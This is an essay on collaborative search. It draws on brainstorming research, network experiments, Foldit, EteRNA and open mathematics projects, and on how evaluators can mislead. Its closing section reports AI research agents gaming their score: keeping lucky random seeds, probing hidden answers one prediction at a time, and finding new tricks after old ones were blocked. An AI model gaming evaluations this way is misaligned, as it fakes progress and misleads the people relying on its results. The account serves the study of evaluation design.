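In this example, tripling the number of ideas raises the expected rating of the best one by only 0.5 points, while increasing the spread by 50% raises it by 0.8. Narrowing the range of ideas therefore lowers the expected rating of the best one, even if the average stays the same. The group also has to recognise its best idea, because an idea picked at random has an expected rating of 5 in the first two rows, however many ideas there are.

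Girotra and colleagues compared teams that worked together throughout with groups whose members worked alone first and then together. They collected about 20 ratings per idea from a panel and asked roughly 40 potential customers whether they would buy a product based on it. The groups that began alone produced about three times as many ideas per unit of time, and both the average quality of their ideas and the quality of their best ideas were higher. They were also better at identifying their best ideas, though both kinds of group did this poorly.

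Members of the teams built on one another's ideas more often, as Osborn recommended, but the ideas built this way were worse on average than the others. Building on an idea might still occasionally produce a large gain. The experiment compares two ways of working together, so it doesn't show that the later group phase improves on continuing alone. A further problem with selection is that people tend to choose feasible ideas over original ones (*Beyond productivity loss in brainstorming groups*).

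Some evidence outside the laboratory favours collaboration. Girotra and colleagues cite a study of patents by Singh and Fleming in which inventors who collaborated had fewer poor inventions and more very good ones, judged by later citations. But a team may have put more total work into an invention than a lone inventor did, and patent records don't allow an equal comparison, as nominal groups do. Companies may also have other reasons to brainstorm. Sutton and Hargadon observed the design firm IDEO and found that brainstorming sessions benefited its engineers and clients in ways that a count of ideas doesn't measure.

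### Larger crowds

Researchers can repeat these comparisons online with many strangers who each work for a few minutes. Little, Chilton, Goldman and Miller (2010), in *Exploring Iterative and Parallel Human Computation Processes*, hired workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The workers described images, invented company names or deciphered blurred text. In the iterative version, each worker saw what earlier workers had produced, while in the parallel version, workers saw no one else's work.

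Seeing earlier work raised the average quality of the descriptions and company names. But the names from the parallel version varied more, so it had a better chance of producing an exceptional one. In the blurred-text task, a bad early guess could mislead everyone who came later, much like the undetected bug in Ought's longest relay.

The timing of examples also matters. Siangliulue, Chan, Gajos and Dow (2015), in *Providing Timely Examples Improves the Quantity and Quality of Generated Ideas*, tested this with 97 people online. Those who could ask for examples had the most novel ideas, and those who received examples automatically when they seemed stuck had the most ideas. People who received them at regular intervals had fewer ideas than people who saw none, probably because some examples interrupted their thinking.

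With thousands of ideas in a pool, the organiser also has to choose which ones to show. In *Toward Collaborative Ideation at Scale* (2015), Siangliulue and colleagues asked crowd workers whether one idea was more similar to a second or a third. A program used many of these answers to arrange the ideas on a map, with similar ones close together. People who saw examples from distant parts of the map then produced more diverse ideas than people who saw random examples.

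A crowd repeats itself less when more ideas are available. Kornish and Ulrich (2011), in *Opportunity Spaces in Innovation*, examined 1,368 ideas from five collections in which people had worked independently, and found little repetition. They estimated that unlimited effort by similar people would yield about 1,000 different ideas on the narrowest topic and more than 2,000 on the broader ones. If 1,000 ideas were all equally likely, 300 independent suggestions would include about 259 different ones. If there were only 200 equally likely ideas, which is about the number Si, Yang and Hashimoto found for a language model, 300 suggestions would include about 156 different ones.

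Ideas that resembled many others tended to be more valuable in Kornish and Ulrich's collections, so an organiser who discards every idea that several people had independently would lose some of the better ones. Independent repetition may be a sign that an idea meets a common need, but repetition is much weaker evidence of this when people have seen the same example.

People who use the same language model may lose some of this independence. In *ChatGPT decreases idea diversity in brainstorming* (2025), Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch reanalysed experiments in which ChatGPT had made people's ideas more creative on average, and found that it had also made them more alike. Asked to invent a toy using a brick and a fan, nine people working separately with ChatGPT named theirs "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

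## When workers should see one another's results

Participants in a brainstorming experiment rarely find out during the session whether an idea works. If every attempt gets a score, other people's results become more useful, because a worker with a bad solution can copy a good one. But everyone may then copy the same solution before anyone finds a better one.

### A model in which sparse networks win

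Lazer and Friedman examined this trade-off with a computer model in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007). Each of 100 simulated workers has a solution made up of 20 yes-or-no choices. The value of each choice depends on several others, so a change that improves one solution may make another worse. Researchers call such a problem a rugged landscape, in which each solution is a location and its score is the height. A worker that makes only small improvements climbs the nearest hill and stays at the top, even if another hill is higher.

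In each round, a worker looks at its neighbours in the network. If one of them has a better score, the worker copies that neighbour's whole solution. Otherwise, it changes one of its own choices and keeps the change if the score rises.

For example, suppose a solution consists of three yes-or-no choices. YYN scores 7, and every solution that differs from it in one choice scores less. The best solution, NNY, scores 10. One worker has found YYN, while another is at NNN, which scores 4 but is one change away from NNY. If the second worker can see the first worker's result, it copies YYN and gets stuck there. If it can't, it may find NNY in the next few rounds, and the others can then copy that.

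If all 100 workers can see one another's results, a good solution can reach everyone in one round. If the workers form a line and see only the results of those next to them, it can take up to 99 rounds. In the model, the fully connected network finds better solutions at first, but the line finds better ones in the long run because workers have more time to explore different hills. On a landscape with only one hill, workers can't get stuck on a lower hill by copying, and the fully connected network is better.

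### Why people did better in dense networks

*Collaborative learning in networks*, by Mason and Watts (2012), reports the opposite result for people. In 256 online experiments, groups of 16 searched a two-dimensional map for the most rewarding spot. Groups whose networks spread information quickly did better, even though the map had features that should have favoured slow networks.

Derex and Boyd (2016) point out in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* that a player on this map could move from any position to any other. A group stuck on a low hill could therefore find a higher one with a single long jump. On Lazer and Friedman's landscape, workers could not make such a jump because they could change only one choice at a time.

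The networks in the map experiment also varied less. Every player had three neighbours, whereas Lazer and Friedman's networks ranged from a line to full connection. And people don't always copy a neighbour who is doing better. Mason and Watts found that the network influenced how often players explored.

Whether a sparse or dense network works better can depend on how workers copy one another. *What Makes Groups Successful?*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes a study in which sparse networks did better when members copied the best solution they could see, and dense networks did better when members copied the most common one. A new discovery starts with one worker, so following the majority probably slows its spread enough to preserve variety even in a dense network.

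People seem to get similar results when they follow a rule like the one Lazer and Friedman's workers used. *Impact of network structure on collective learning* (Brackbill and Centola, 2020) reports 16 competitions in which data scientists adopted only solutions better than their own. In every trial, the slower network's average and best solutions were both better.

In *Propagation of innovations in networked groups* (Mason, Jones and Goldstone, 2008), people guessed numbers and saw their neighbours' scores. The best network depended on how much exploration the problem needed. *Copy or collaborate?* (2025) uses a computer model to distinguish copying solutions from working on them together. Groups that only copy often do worse than people working independently, and they do better in sparse networks than in dense ones. Dense networks work better when members mainly collaborate, because partners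 with different skills can find improvements that neither would find alone.

### Contact every third round

Workers can also take breaks from seeing one another's results. *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence* (Bernstein, Shore and Lazer, 2018) tested this with groups of three. Each person had 17 rounds of up to 50 seconds to find the shortest route through 25 cities and back to the start, and saw the length of their route after each round. Some people saw the other two members' latest routes every round, some every third round, and some never.

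| | Constant contact | Intermittent contact | No contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials in which someone found the shortest route | 33.3% | 48.3% | 44.1% |
| Average excess distance, compared with intermittent contact | About 9% less | – | About 42% more |
| Different routes tried per group | 21.4 | 27.5 | 30.5 |
| Rounds in which a player was close to the answer | 18.5% | 10.6% | 8.0% |
| Share of those rounds in which the player improved | 2.9% | 8.9% | 7.1% |

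Excess distance is how much longer a route was than the shortest one. The comparison adjusts for the map and the players' skill. A player counted as close to the answer if 22 or 23 of the route's 25 legs were right and nobody in the group had yet found the shortest route.

Players in constant contact were close to the answer most often, but they seldom improved from there. Players without contact explored more, but those with bad routes had nothing to copy. Players in intermittent contact did well on average and had a good chance of finding the shortest route. They found it more often than players without contact, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment shows only that occasional contact raised the average without reducing the chance of finding the shortest route.

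Players with the best route in their group also benefited. In the intermittent groups, they improved most in the rounds when they saw the others' routes, even though those routes were worse than their own. A worse route can still contain a correct leg that the best one lacks, and after two rounds of working alone, the others' routes contained more such legs.

In further trials, players could also reload their own best earlier route with one click. This improved their average routes but reduced the number of different routes they tried by 20% to 29%. With this option, all three kinds of group found the shortest route in 38% to 39% of trials. A shared record that always offers workers the best solution so far may have a similar effect, even if they never see one another's current work.

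### Groups that must combine discoveries

Derex and Boyd tested a task that requires two lines of discoveries. Players had 72 attempts to develop a remedy for an imaginary virus by combining three ingredients. One of the 56 possible combinations of the six initial ingredients gives access to a new ingredient, A1, and another gives access to B1. A1 can lead to A2 and then A3, and B1 can lead to B2 and then B3. A player needs both A3 and B3 to get any further.

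All groups had six members. In fully connected groups, everyone saw everyone else's remedies after each attempt. Partly connected groups consisted of three pairs, and for the first 36 attempts players saw only their partner's remedies. After that, one player at a time visited another pair for three attempts and then returned. With 12 groups of each kind, these are the shares that made each discovery:

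| Discovery | Fully connected | Partly connected |
|---|---|---|
| A3 | 50% | 92% |
| B3 | 33% | 67% |
| Both | 0% | 58% |

The fully connected groups led at first. When someone found a useful ingredient, the other players usually adopted it within two attempts. The group then continued along that path, because going back to simple ingredients from the other path would have lowered everyone's score. On average, these groups reached their best remedy after only 35 attempts.

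Isolation doesn't guarantee variety. In three of the partly connected groups, all three pairs followed the same path, so they had nothing to combine. If each pair chose a path at random, this would happen in a quarter of groups, or three out of 12. With six separate subgroups, it would happen in one out of 32 groups.

Derex and Boyd designed the task so that progress required combining the two paths, and players could easily learn a discovery by looking up its recipe. Outside the laboratory, a very small group may lose knowledge or make discoveries too slowly. In a later model, presented in *Divide and conquer* (Derex, Perreault and Boyd, 2018), an intermediate degree of separation led to the most accumulated knowledge.

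### Publishing unfinished solutions

Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, tested sharing on a much longer task. They recruited 733 people through TopCoder, a programming contest website, to write a program that compares and labels genetic sequences. Harvard Medical School researchers supplied the problem. The contest lasted two weeks, and an automatic evaluator scored each program's accuracy and speed.

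The researchers randomly divided the participants into three groups with similar skills. In one, everyone could read each program as soon as its author submitted it. In another, programs stayed private until the end. In the third, programs stayed private for the first week and were open to everyone in the second.

| | Open throughout | Open in the second week | Private until the end |
|---|---|---|---|
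| People who submitted a program | 33 | 43 | 46 |
| Submissions | 99 | 236 | 319 |
| Different approaches | 19 | 25 | 27 |
| Median final score | 11 | 24 | 13 |
| Best final score | 100 | 83 | 71 |

Participants reported working 10.0 hours on average in the open group and 14.1 in the private one. Multiplying each average by the number who submitted gives totals of about 330 and 650 hours, so the open group produced a much better program with about half the work.

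Variety fell partly because people made fewer attempts and partly because they converged on similar approaches. All the open group's submissions used approaches that ranked in the top half of those tried in the whole experiment, judged by each approach's highest score. Thirty of the 33 people who submitted programs had read others' code, looking at 34 programs each on average.

Sharing also changed the rewards. In the open group, half the prize money went to the top programs and half to people whose earlier code the winners said they had used. Boudreau and Lakhani expected this to weaken incentives and reduce effort, and effort did fall. Some people may also have read the leading programs and decided they couldn't compete. An organiser who gives software agents a fixed budget can avoid this loss of effort, but not necessarily the loss of variety.

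Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn (2022) model a related incentive in *Experimentation in Networks*. People who can learn from their neighbours' successes experiment less themselves, so a denser network produces less information in total. People are best off at an intermediate density, where they still have enough reason to experiment and discoveries can still spread.

The open group's higher best score seems to conflict with the route experiment, where breaks were an advantage. The open group may have settled on a good approach early and then only had to refine it. If its early leader had used a poor approach, openness might have kept the group on that approach. Chance could also explain the ranking, since there was only one group per condition. Boudreau and Lakhani warn against treating the higher performance as a general result. The differences in effort and variety are more convincing because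 the group that opened halfway falls between the other two on both.

### Nineteen contests with visible code

MathWorks, which makes the programming language MATLAB, ran contests in which all contestants could see, copy and modify one another's code. *In Praise of Tweaking* (Gulley, 2004) calls the format wiki-like and describes it as a way to explore what would persuade people to share ideas with competitors. *Flexible learning, rather than inveterate innovation or copying, drives cumulative knowledge gain* (Miu, Gulley and colleagues, 2020) analyses 19 contests held between 1998 and 2012, in which 1,964 people submitted 45,793 valid entries.

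Miu, Gulley and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests*, had earlier divided the entries into tweaks, which made small changes to the current best program, and leaps, which made much larger ones. Sixteen tweaks improved on the leading program for every leap that did. Leaps varied far more in performance, so a person who tried one risked a much worse score for the chance of a large gain.

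Most entries borrowed from only a few earlier ones, but those earlier entries had borrowed from others in turn, so the leading programs gradually combined ideas from many people. A worker could use all of these ideas by copying one program, without reading the history behind it. The programs also became more alike during each contest as people focused on refining the best ones.

Some convergence would be natural as people learned what worked, and no contest kept its code private for comparison, so the data can't show how much of the lost variety came from sharing. The 16 to 1 ratio also depends on how often people attempted each kind of change, so it doesn't mean that an organiser should discourage leaps. *Flexible learning*, by the same researchers, found that progress came mainly from people who switched between copying and innovating, rather than from those who nearly always did one or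 the other.

### How often, with whom and what to share

The best time to start sharing depends partly on the deadline. If Derex and Boyd had stopped after 36 attempts, the fully connected groups would have been ahead. With more time, workers can first develop different solutions separately. The separation has to last long enough for each group to make progress, since frequent contact lets one group's discovery replace another's before the second group has built on its own. This happened in two of the partly connected groups, where everyone switched to the same path after a visit revealed a better remedy.

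Intermittent contact also requires the same worker to be present before and after each break, but a worker with ten minutes may stop before the first exchange. An organiser could instead keep several separate records, have a series of workers continue each one, and let every fifth worker, say, read another series' record. Islands in evolutionary program search work in a similar way. The organiser could also give each series a different starting direction, as in the experiment with nine Claude agents, so that variety doesn't depend on chance.

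If the approaches complement one another, workers need to see more than the best solution. A scoreboard with only the top few entries would have hidden many of the routes whose correct legs helped the leaders. The teams that packed tiles and shrank digit-recognition programs benefited similarly. Their rule of keeping at least one difference when copying offers some protection against everyone converging.

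Sharing scores may reduce variety less than sharing solutions. Boudreau and Lakhani's private group could see everyone's scores and rankings throughout, yet it tried the most approaches. Workers who see a high score learn that a better solution exists, but not what it is. But every group saw the scores, so the experiment can't show whether hiding them would have led to even more variety.

Observations can be safer to share early than explanations. In *Facts and Figuring*, Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015) studied 16-person networks and found that dense clusters, in which a person's contacts also know one another, led people to gather more diverse information but propose less diverse theories. In the crash hunt, engineers could therefore post the time of every crash immediately, but wait to say they suspect the database until their colleagues have formed their own theories.

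Workers can also put failures in the same early record if they include the evidence and not just a verdict. Like an early success, an early note that "the clock isn't the problem" could lead everyone away from the right branch.

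## Foldit, EteRNA and open mathematics projects

Volunteers have used public websites to carry out some much longer searches. In the online games Foldit and EteRNA, they predict or design the shapes of biological molecules, and in open mathematics projects they look for proofs together.

### How Foldit works

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Foldit grew out of Rosetta@home, a project that used volunteers' computers to search for these shapes. David Baker, the biochemist behind both projects, recalls in the 2020 interview *Protein designer David Baker* that volunteers who watched the search on their screen savers wrote to say they could do better.

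A Foldit player sees a three-dimensional model of a protein, with markers for problems such as overlapping atoms or gaps in the core. The player can pull on the chain, rotate parts of it, freeze them or connect them with virtual rubber bands. Automatic tools called "shake" and "wiggle" then make fine adjustments. The score is the negative of the energy that Rosetta, the scientists' own software, calculates for the model. Proteins tend to fold into the shape with the lowest energy, so a high score suggests an accurate model.

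Members of a group can share partly folded structures, while groups compete with each other. Groups therefore work somewhat like the islands in evolutionary program search, though players can also share their methods with everyone.

In *Predicting protein structures with a multiplayer online game*, Cooper, Khatib and colleagues (2010) tested Foldit players on ten proteins whose structures weren't yet public. The players' best-scoring models were more accurate than those of an automated Rosetta method on five proteins and about equally accurate on three. Rosetta's models were closer on the other two, but still basically wrong.

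In one puzzle, two neighbouring strands of the protein were in each other's places. To swap them, a player had to unravel much of the structure, which made the score much worse until the strands were in position. The top player did this within two hours and ended 1.4 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) from the true structure by a standard measure of distance, compared with 4.5 for Rosetta, the automated method. Rosetta had also generated some partly swapped structures but discarded them because they scored poorly. Only 8% of players managed the swap, so it probably helped that many people tried.

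Players were better at recognising and correcting mistakes in a partly correct model than at working from a completely unfolded chain.

### Three teammates and a viral protein

In 2011, Foldit players helped determine the structure of a protease, an enzyme that a monkey virus needs to mature. Researchers had failed to solve the structure for over a decade. They had X-ray measurements of the protease's crystals but needed a fairly accurate model to interpret them. *Crystal structure of a monomeric retroviral protease* (Khatib, DiMaio and colleagues, 2011) describes how the researchers gave players ten rough models and three weeks to improve them.

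Three members of one group succeeded by building on one another's work. The player spvincent greatly improved a starting model, grabhorn then improved its core, and mimi moved a misplaced loop. Using mimi's model, the researchers found an almost certainly correct solution within hours and the final structure a few days later.

The three players worked in a short relay, but without the ten-minute turns of Ought's experiment. Each could study the inherited model for as long as necessary and see from the score whether a change helped. The X-ray measurements then provided a separate check, since a model can have a good energy score and still be wrong.

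Players had done worse in an earlier prediction contest, where many starting models had already been through Rosetta's optimisation. Almost any change lowered the score, so players made tiny adjustments to structures that were badly wrong. Requiring them to move a minimum distance from the starting model didn't help much. For the last target, the researchers kept the parts they knew were roughly right and rebuilt the rest at random. This lowered the initial score, but players then produced the best-ranked model for the contest's hardest refinement problem. If an organiser always passes on the highest-scoring result, the next worker may get the one that is hardest to improve.

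### How recipes spread

Foldit players can also write "recipes", small programs that carry out a series of moves. They can keep a recipe private, share it with their group or publish it for anyone to copy and modify. In *Algorithm discovery by protein folding game players*, Khatib, Cooper and colleagues (2011) tracked how recipes spread. Over three and a half months in 2010, 568 players wrote 5,202 recipes, and 721 players ran recipes 158,682 times.

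The most popular recipe was Blue Fuse, which a player called vertex developed from another player's public recipe. Blue Fuse makes the protein contract and relax by repeatedly weakening and restoring the force that keeps atoms apart, and it saves the best structure it finds. Other players then produced many versions of it.

During the same period, scientists in Baker's laboratory independently developed a very similar method, Fast Relax. On a test set of 62 proteins, Blue Fuse was more efficient than the laboratory's previously published method but less efficient than Fast Relax. But players had only simplified versions of Rosetta's tools. When the researchers rebuilt Fast Relax with those tools, Blue Fuse did better in runs of less than 200 seconds. Players ran Blue Fuse for an average of 122 seconds.

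A worker can run a recipe without knowing how its author arrived at it, which can save a lot of reading. But the researchers found no recipe that produced top models without human help. Players still had to decide when to use each recipe and on which part of the protein, and the best players used some recipes at different stages from everyone else. In National Geographic's *Foldit tapping the wisdom of computer gamers to solve tough scientific puzzles*, one player describes noticing which areas "don't look right", a kind of judgment that a recipe doesn't pass on.

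### Proteins that players designed

Designing a protein is a more open-ended search than predicting the shape of an existing one. A chain of 100 amino acids has about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences (*Protein engineering*, 2026). In *De novo protein design by citizen scientists* (2019), Koepnick, Flatten and colleagues gave players a straight chain of 60 to 100 amino acids and seven days to design both a shape and a sequence that would fold into it.

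The game saved each player's model every two to five minutes, so the researchers could reconstruct the search. Players often went back to an earlier version and tried another path, which produced a tree with many branches. A typical automated design method had only two branch points.

At first, the top-scoring designs were useless. They were long, stretched-out spirals, or helices, that had low energy but no core to hold them in a particular shape. The researchers added rules that required a compact core, and later changed the game twice more. The table gives the results when they made the designs in the laboratory:

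| Main change to the game | Designs tested | Designs that folded |
|---|---|---|
| Designs must have a compact core | 12 | 6 |
| No more than half of a design may consist of helices | 37 | 4 |
| Larger penalty for strained chains, and better design tools | 97 | 46 |

The limit on helices was necessary because players had learned that bundles of helices scored best and had stopped trying anything else. Their new designs looked good and scored well, but parts of the chain were under too much strain. Rosetta had been underestimating the energy of this strain. Scientists hadn't noticed because they usually built models from pieces of natural proteins, which seldom have this problem. A correction for this is now standard in Rosetta.

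The 56 successful designs had 20 different overall shapes, including one unknown in nature. The low success rate in the middle row shows how much the players depended on the evaluator, and more players would only have found more designs with the same flaw.

### EteRNA and its laboratory

EteRNA adds laboratory tests to the search. RNA is a chain of four kinds of building block, usually written A, C, G and U, which can pair up and fold the chain into a shape. A player typically receives a target shape and a chain made entirely of A's, and changes the letters until the chain should fold into that shape (Rowles, 2013, *Power to the people*). The game's estimates of folding energy are imperfect, so a laboratory makes some of the designs, measures how they fold and returns the results to all the players. According to Carnegie Mellon University (2014), the laboratory could at first make 30 designs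 a month, and later a thousand.

*RNA design rules from a massive open laboratory* (Lee, Kladwang and colleagues, 2014) describes a community of 37,000 people. Players used the results of dozens of laboratory rounds to propose design rules, and the researchers used machine learning to combine the best rules into a program, EteRNABot. In a year of tests on a dozen new structures, both the players and EteRNABot did significantly better than earlier algorithms.

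One of the rules, capping, recommends strong G–C pairs at the ends of paired sections. Lee told Carnegie Mellon University that most players recognised visual patterns. Some of their rules made no sense to the scientists at first, but people who followed them had better results. EteRNABot's success suggests that the rules preserved much of what players had learned, since a program could use them without the players' experience. With Foldit's recipes, a person still had to choose which one to use.

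Players also studied what makes a target difficult. Stanford Medicine's *Journal to publish paper by video gamers* (2016) reports that they found symmetrical structures harder to design, and that algorithms independently confirmed this. Players were lead authors of the resulting paper. The community's hardest puzzles became Eterna100, which *DesiRNA* (2025) describes as a standard test for design algorithms.

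### The games alongside AI

AI programs such as AlphaFold can now predict the structures of most proteins from their sequences, so scientists have much less need for players to do this, and Foldit has moved on to other tasks. In *Reconstructing biological molecules with help from video gamers* (2025), players improved structural models that researchers had built from experiments.

In *Drugit* (2025), players designed several thousand small molecules over ten rounds to try to attach to a protein of interest in drug research. Software and a panel of experts selected candidates for laboratory testing, and one of these attached to the protein in the way its designer had intended. This shows that a volunteer can have a good idea for a drug molecule, but comparing volunteers with AI would require equal numbers of candidates from each.

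EteRNA lets people and programs work on the same puzzles. Players could use any algorithm they liked to design the RNA switches described in *Crowdsourced RNA design discovers diverse, reversible, efficient, self-contained molecular switches* (2022). In a more recent round, the laboratory tested 20 designs from *gRNAde* (2025), an AI design program, for each of ten targets, alongside other participants' designs. *Compact RNA sensors for increasingly complex functions of multiple inputs* (2025) describes a series of progressively harder puzzles for players, which began with sensors for one RNA molecule and built up to sensors that respond to combinations of several.

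### The first Polymath project

In early 2009, the mathematician Timothy Gowers invited readers of his blog to look for a more elementary proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem than the existing one. One case of the theorem concerns grids with three positions in each dimension, like those used for cap sets. This case states that any set containing a fixed share of the points, however small, must include a certain kind of line if the grid has enough dimensions.

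Gowers asked participants to post small ideas early, even if they might be wrong, and not to work on them alone for weeks. Participants could therefore see failed ideas as well as promising ones. By Gowers and Michael Nielsen's count, 27 people wrote about 800 mathematical comments in 37 days, by which time the group had essentially found a proof. The proof used a different approach from the one Gowers first suggested.

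The comments came to about 170,000 words. At 200 words a minute, reading them would have taken a newcomer about 14 hours, even without stopping to think about the mathematics. Regular participants could keep up because they read the comments as they appeared, but someone with only ten minutes would have needed a summary.

In *The Equational Theories Project*, Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025) point out another limit of this format. People had to review the contributions and fit them together, which would be impossible with millions of statements to check.

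### Twenty-two million implications

The Equational Theories Project, which Terence Tao and others began in September 2024, used computer-checked proofs to avoid this limit. It studied 4,694 simple laws that an operation combining two things might obey. For example, the commutative law states that *x* ◇ *y* = *y* ◇ *x*, and the associative law states that (*x* ◇ *y*) ◇ *z* = *x* ◇ (*y* ◇ *z*). For each ordered pair of different laws, participants tried to determine whether every operation that obeys the first also obeys the second, which gave 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 possible implications.

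Rock, paper, scissors disproves one of them, that commutativity implies associativity. Let *x* ◇ *y* be the winner of *x* and *y*. The operation is commutative because the order doesn't matter. But (rock ◇ paper) ◇ scissors gives scissors, while rock ◇ (paper ◇ scissors) gives rock, so it isn't associative. The same example disproves every other implication from a law the operation satisfies to one it doesn't.

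This let programs settle most of the cases quickly. A set of 524 small operations disproved about 13.6 million of the 13.9 million false implications. Many other results followed by logic. For example, if law A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. Contributors had to formalize fewer than 600,000 results directly in the proof language Lean.

The project listed every pair of laws from the start, so in one sense it was as easy to divide as checking 1,000 files. The exploratory part was finding methods, which nobody could list in advance. A method that failed on a hard implication might still work on thousands of easier ones, so it was often still useful. About two dozen false implications needed delicate constructions of their own, and the hardest took several months.

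More than 50 people contributed. Organisers posted tasks, which contributors could claim and later give up, and software let only one person claim each task at a time. In an earlier project, Tao had tracked the claims by hand. Lean checked each submitted proof, and maintainers reviewed the code. By April 2025, the project had settled every implication.

The language models of the time helped mainly with code for visual tools, while older automated theorem provers did far more of the mathematics. Current language models could probably do a much larger share of it.

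### Who did most of the work

Anyone could join these projects, but relatively small groups did much of the work. Cooper and colleagues credit more than 57,000 Foldit players, while 721 people ran recipes during the recipe study. The first number covers a longer period and probably includes many people who played only briefly, so the difference in effort is hard to judge.

Players ran 5,488 different recipes, but 26 of these accounted for 43% of all runs, and Blue Fuse alone for 15%. About 15 people wrote those 26, including spvincent, the first of the three players who improved the protease model. The 56 successful protein designs were less concentrated, coming from 36 players. The most prolific player made ten, and 19 were collaborations between two or more players.

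In a search, it isn't necessarily a problem when most players use the same few recipes, because everyone can use one very good recipe. It also makes a record with thousands of entries manageable. Players mostly learned about good recipes by word of mouth and judged them partly by their authors' reputations. Relying on reputation saved time, but a good recipe by an unknown author could easily go unnoticed.

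The leading contributors also had much more time than the short-lived workers in a relay. Khatib and colleagues describe Foldit players as becoming highly skilled through extended play. The records can't show how much of this skill came from practice, because talented players may also be more likely to keep playing. Either way, an organiser can't assume that the same number of hours from newcomers would produce the same results.

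The mathematics project also depended on people who stayed. A contributor could work on a few implications without understanding the rest, but the maintainers had to know the whole project well enough to create tasks, review code and help people who were stuck. Tao kept a daily log during the busiest period. Bolan and colleagues write that the project had too few maintainers at the start, which led to design choices that were hard to undo. In one case, contributors developed a theory in Lean before realising that Lean's standard library already included it. The system for claiming tasks couldn't have prevented this, because it compared tasks only with each other.

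## Checking results and correcting a faulty shared record

A maintainer who knows a whole project may notice a mistake that a short-lived worker would build on. Most searches have few such maintainers, so they need checks both when a worker adds an entry that others will rely on and when the search produces a final answer.

Testing only the final answer can show that something is wrong without showing where. In Ought's longest relay, for example, a bug remained until the 41st player. Errors in entries also accumulate. Suppose a result depends on 30 entries, each with a 98% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, all 30 are right only 55% of the time. If workers check each new entry and correct nine errors out of ten, this rises to 94%. Checking takes time, so workers should probably focus on the entries that the most later work depends on.

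### What different evaluators guarantee

| Evaluator | What a pass shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The formal statement follows from its assumptions | The formal statement may differ from what people meant |
| Hidden test set | The candidate did well on examples that workers couldn't see | Some bad candidates pass by luck |
| Visible score | The candidate did well on a known test | Workers can fit their candidates to the test |
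| Another worker's opinion | Another worker found the result convincing | Both workers may share the same wrong assumption |

A proof checker gives the strongest guarantee, because submitting more false proofs doesn't make one more likely to pass. But someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended one. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, points out a gap between the theorem in the text of OpenAI's preprint on matrix multiplication and its formalization in Lean.

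Most other evaluators sometimes accept a wrong answer. Suppose an attempt is correct with probability *p*, and is wrong but passes anyway with probability *f*. If workers keep trying until something passes, the result is correct with probability

*p* / (*p* + *f*).

More attempts make a pass more likely, but they don't change the fraction of passing results that are correct. If *f* is 1%, a passing result is correct 98% of the time on an easy problem where *p* is 50%, but only 9% of the time on a hard one where *p* is 0.1%. A pass is therefore least reliable on the problems that need the most attempts.

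Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had models write short programs, accepted those that passed a small set of tests, and then checked them against a much larger set. Weaker models more often wrote programs that passed the small set but failed the large one. When the researchers counted a wrong program as a loss, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even ignoring the computation each attempt used. The models are old, but the limit on useful attempts applies to any worker with an imperfect evaluator.

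### False successes in a large search

If a test passes 1 in 100 bad candidates by luck, a search that tries 10,000 of them will have about 100 false successes. If the search also tries ten good candidates and all of them pass, only ten of its about 110 successes are real.

Retesting the 110 candidates on new examples removes most of the false positives. About one of the 100 bad candidates passes again by luck, so ten of the remaining 11 are good. On the original examples, the same 100 would pass again. If candidates passed because of a bug in the evaluator, new examples won't help, and another worker has to replicate the result with separately written code.

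Luck also inflates the top score. If 10,000 candidates are equally good and their scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best score will be about 3.9 points too high. That candidate will usually score closer to the average on a fresh test.

In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent looked for a way to predict a model's score on 107 tasks from its results on 32 of them. It could check its methods against six models, while the researchers held out a seventh. Over the 34 methods it tried, the error on the six models fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. The error on the seventh rose from 3.90 to 4.00, so all the apparent progress was specific to the six.

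New tests are quick and inexpensive in mathematics and program search. Zitnik (2026) points out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that each test in biomedicine is slow and costly and gives only partial information. An organiser in that field may be able to replicate the results for only a few leading candidates.

A false success does more harm in a shared record, because other workers build on it. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) studied this in *AIRA2*, using eight parallel workers that wrote prediction programs and shared a database. In one version, each worker chose its own test examples and reported its own score. Programs with lucky examples kept high scores and misled later workers. Sometimes a bug in a worker's evaluation code gave a perfect score, which ended all further progress.

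In the other version, the researchers divided the data once for everybody. Workers trained on 80% of it, separate software scored their programs on another 10%, and the last 10% decided the final choice. Workers saw scores but not the answers. These are the average percentile ranks against human competitors:

| Scoring | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Workers report their own scores | 56.8 | 56.3 |
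| Separate software scores every program on the same hidden data | 71.8 | 76.0 |

The last 10% mattered little, since choosing the final program by its score during the search worked almost as well. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that inconsistent scoring, rather than memorised data, had held the workers back. They expect that overfitting could still become a problem in longer searches.

When workers never communicate, the organiser can have trouble choosing the best result at the end. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) suggests that independent runs are hard to rank because each uses a test of its own design, so their scores aren't on a common scale. The paper doesn't test this hypothesis.

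### How automated researchers gamed their score

Hidden answers don't stop a worker from learning about them through repeated submissions. The nine Claude agents that worked on weak-to-strong supervision had unlimited submissions. Wen and colleagues describe several ways in which they, or agents in related trials, raised their scores without finding a better method:

- They trained the same model with many random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices), submitted the results and kept the luckiest. In an extreme case, an agent used the winner to train the next generation of models and repeated the process.
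- They found patterns in the data. In mathematics, the most common answer to a problem was often the right one. In coding, they grouped solutions by the model that seemed to have written them and worked out which groups were more often correct.
- They changed one prediction at a time and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the hidden answer. One approach was to do this for the five examples they were least sure about.
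- They ran the code they were supposed to judge, which made the weak teacher's labels unnecessary.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and after they blocked some, the agents found others. Limiting submissions worked only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work. With any practical limit, the agents planned their submissions more carefully and still used the same tricks.

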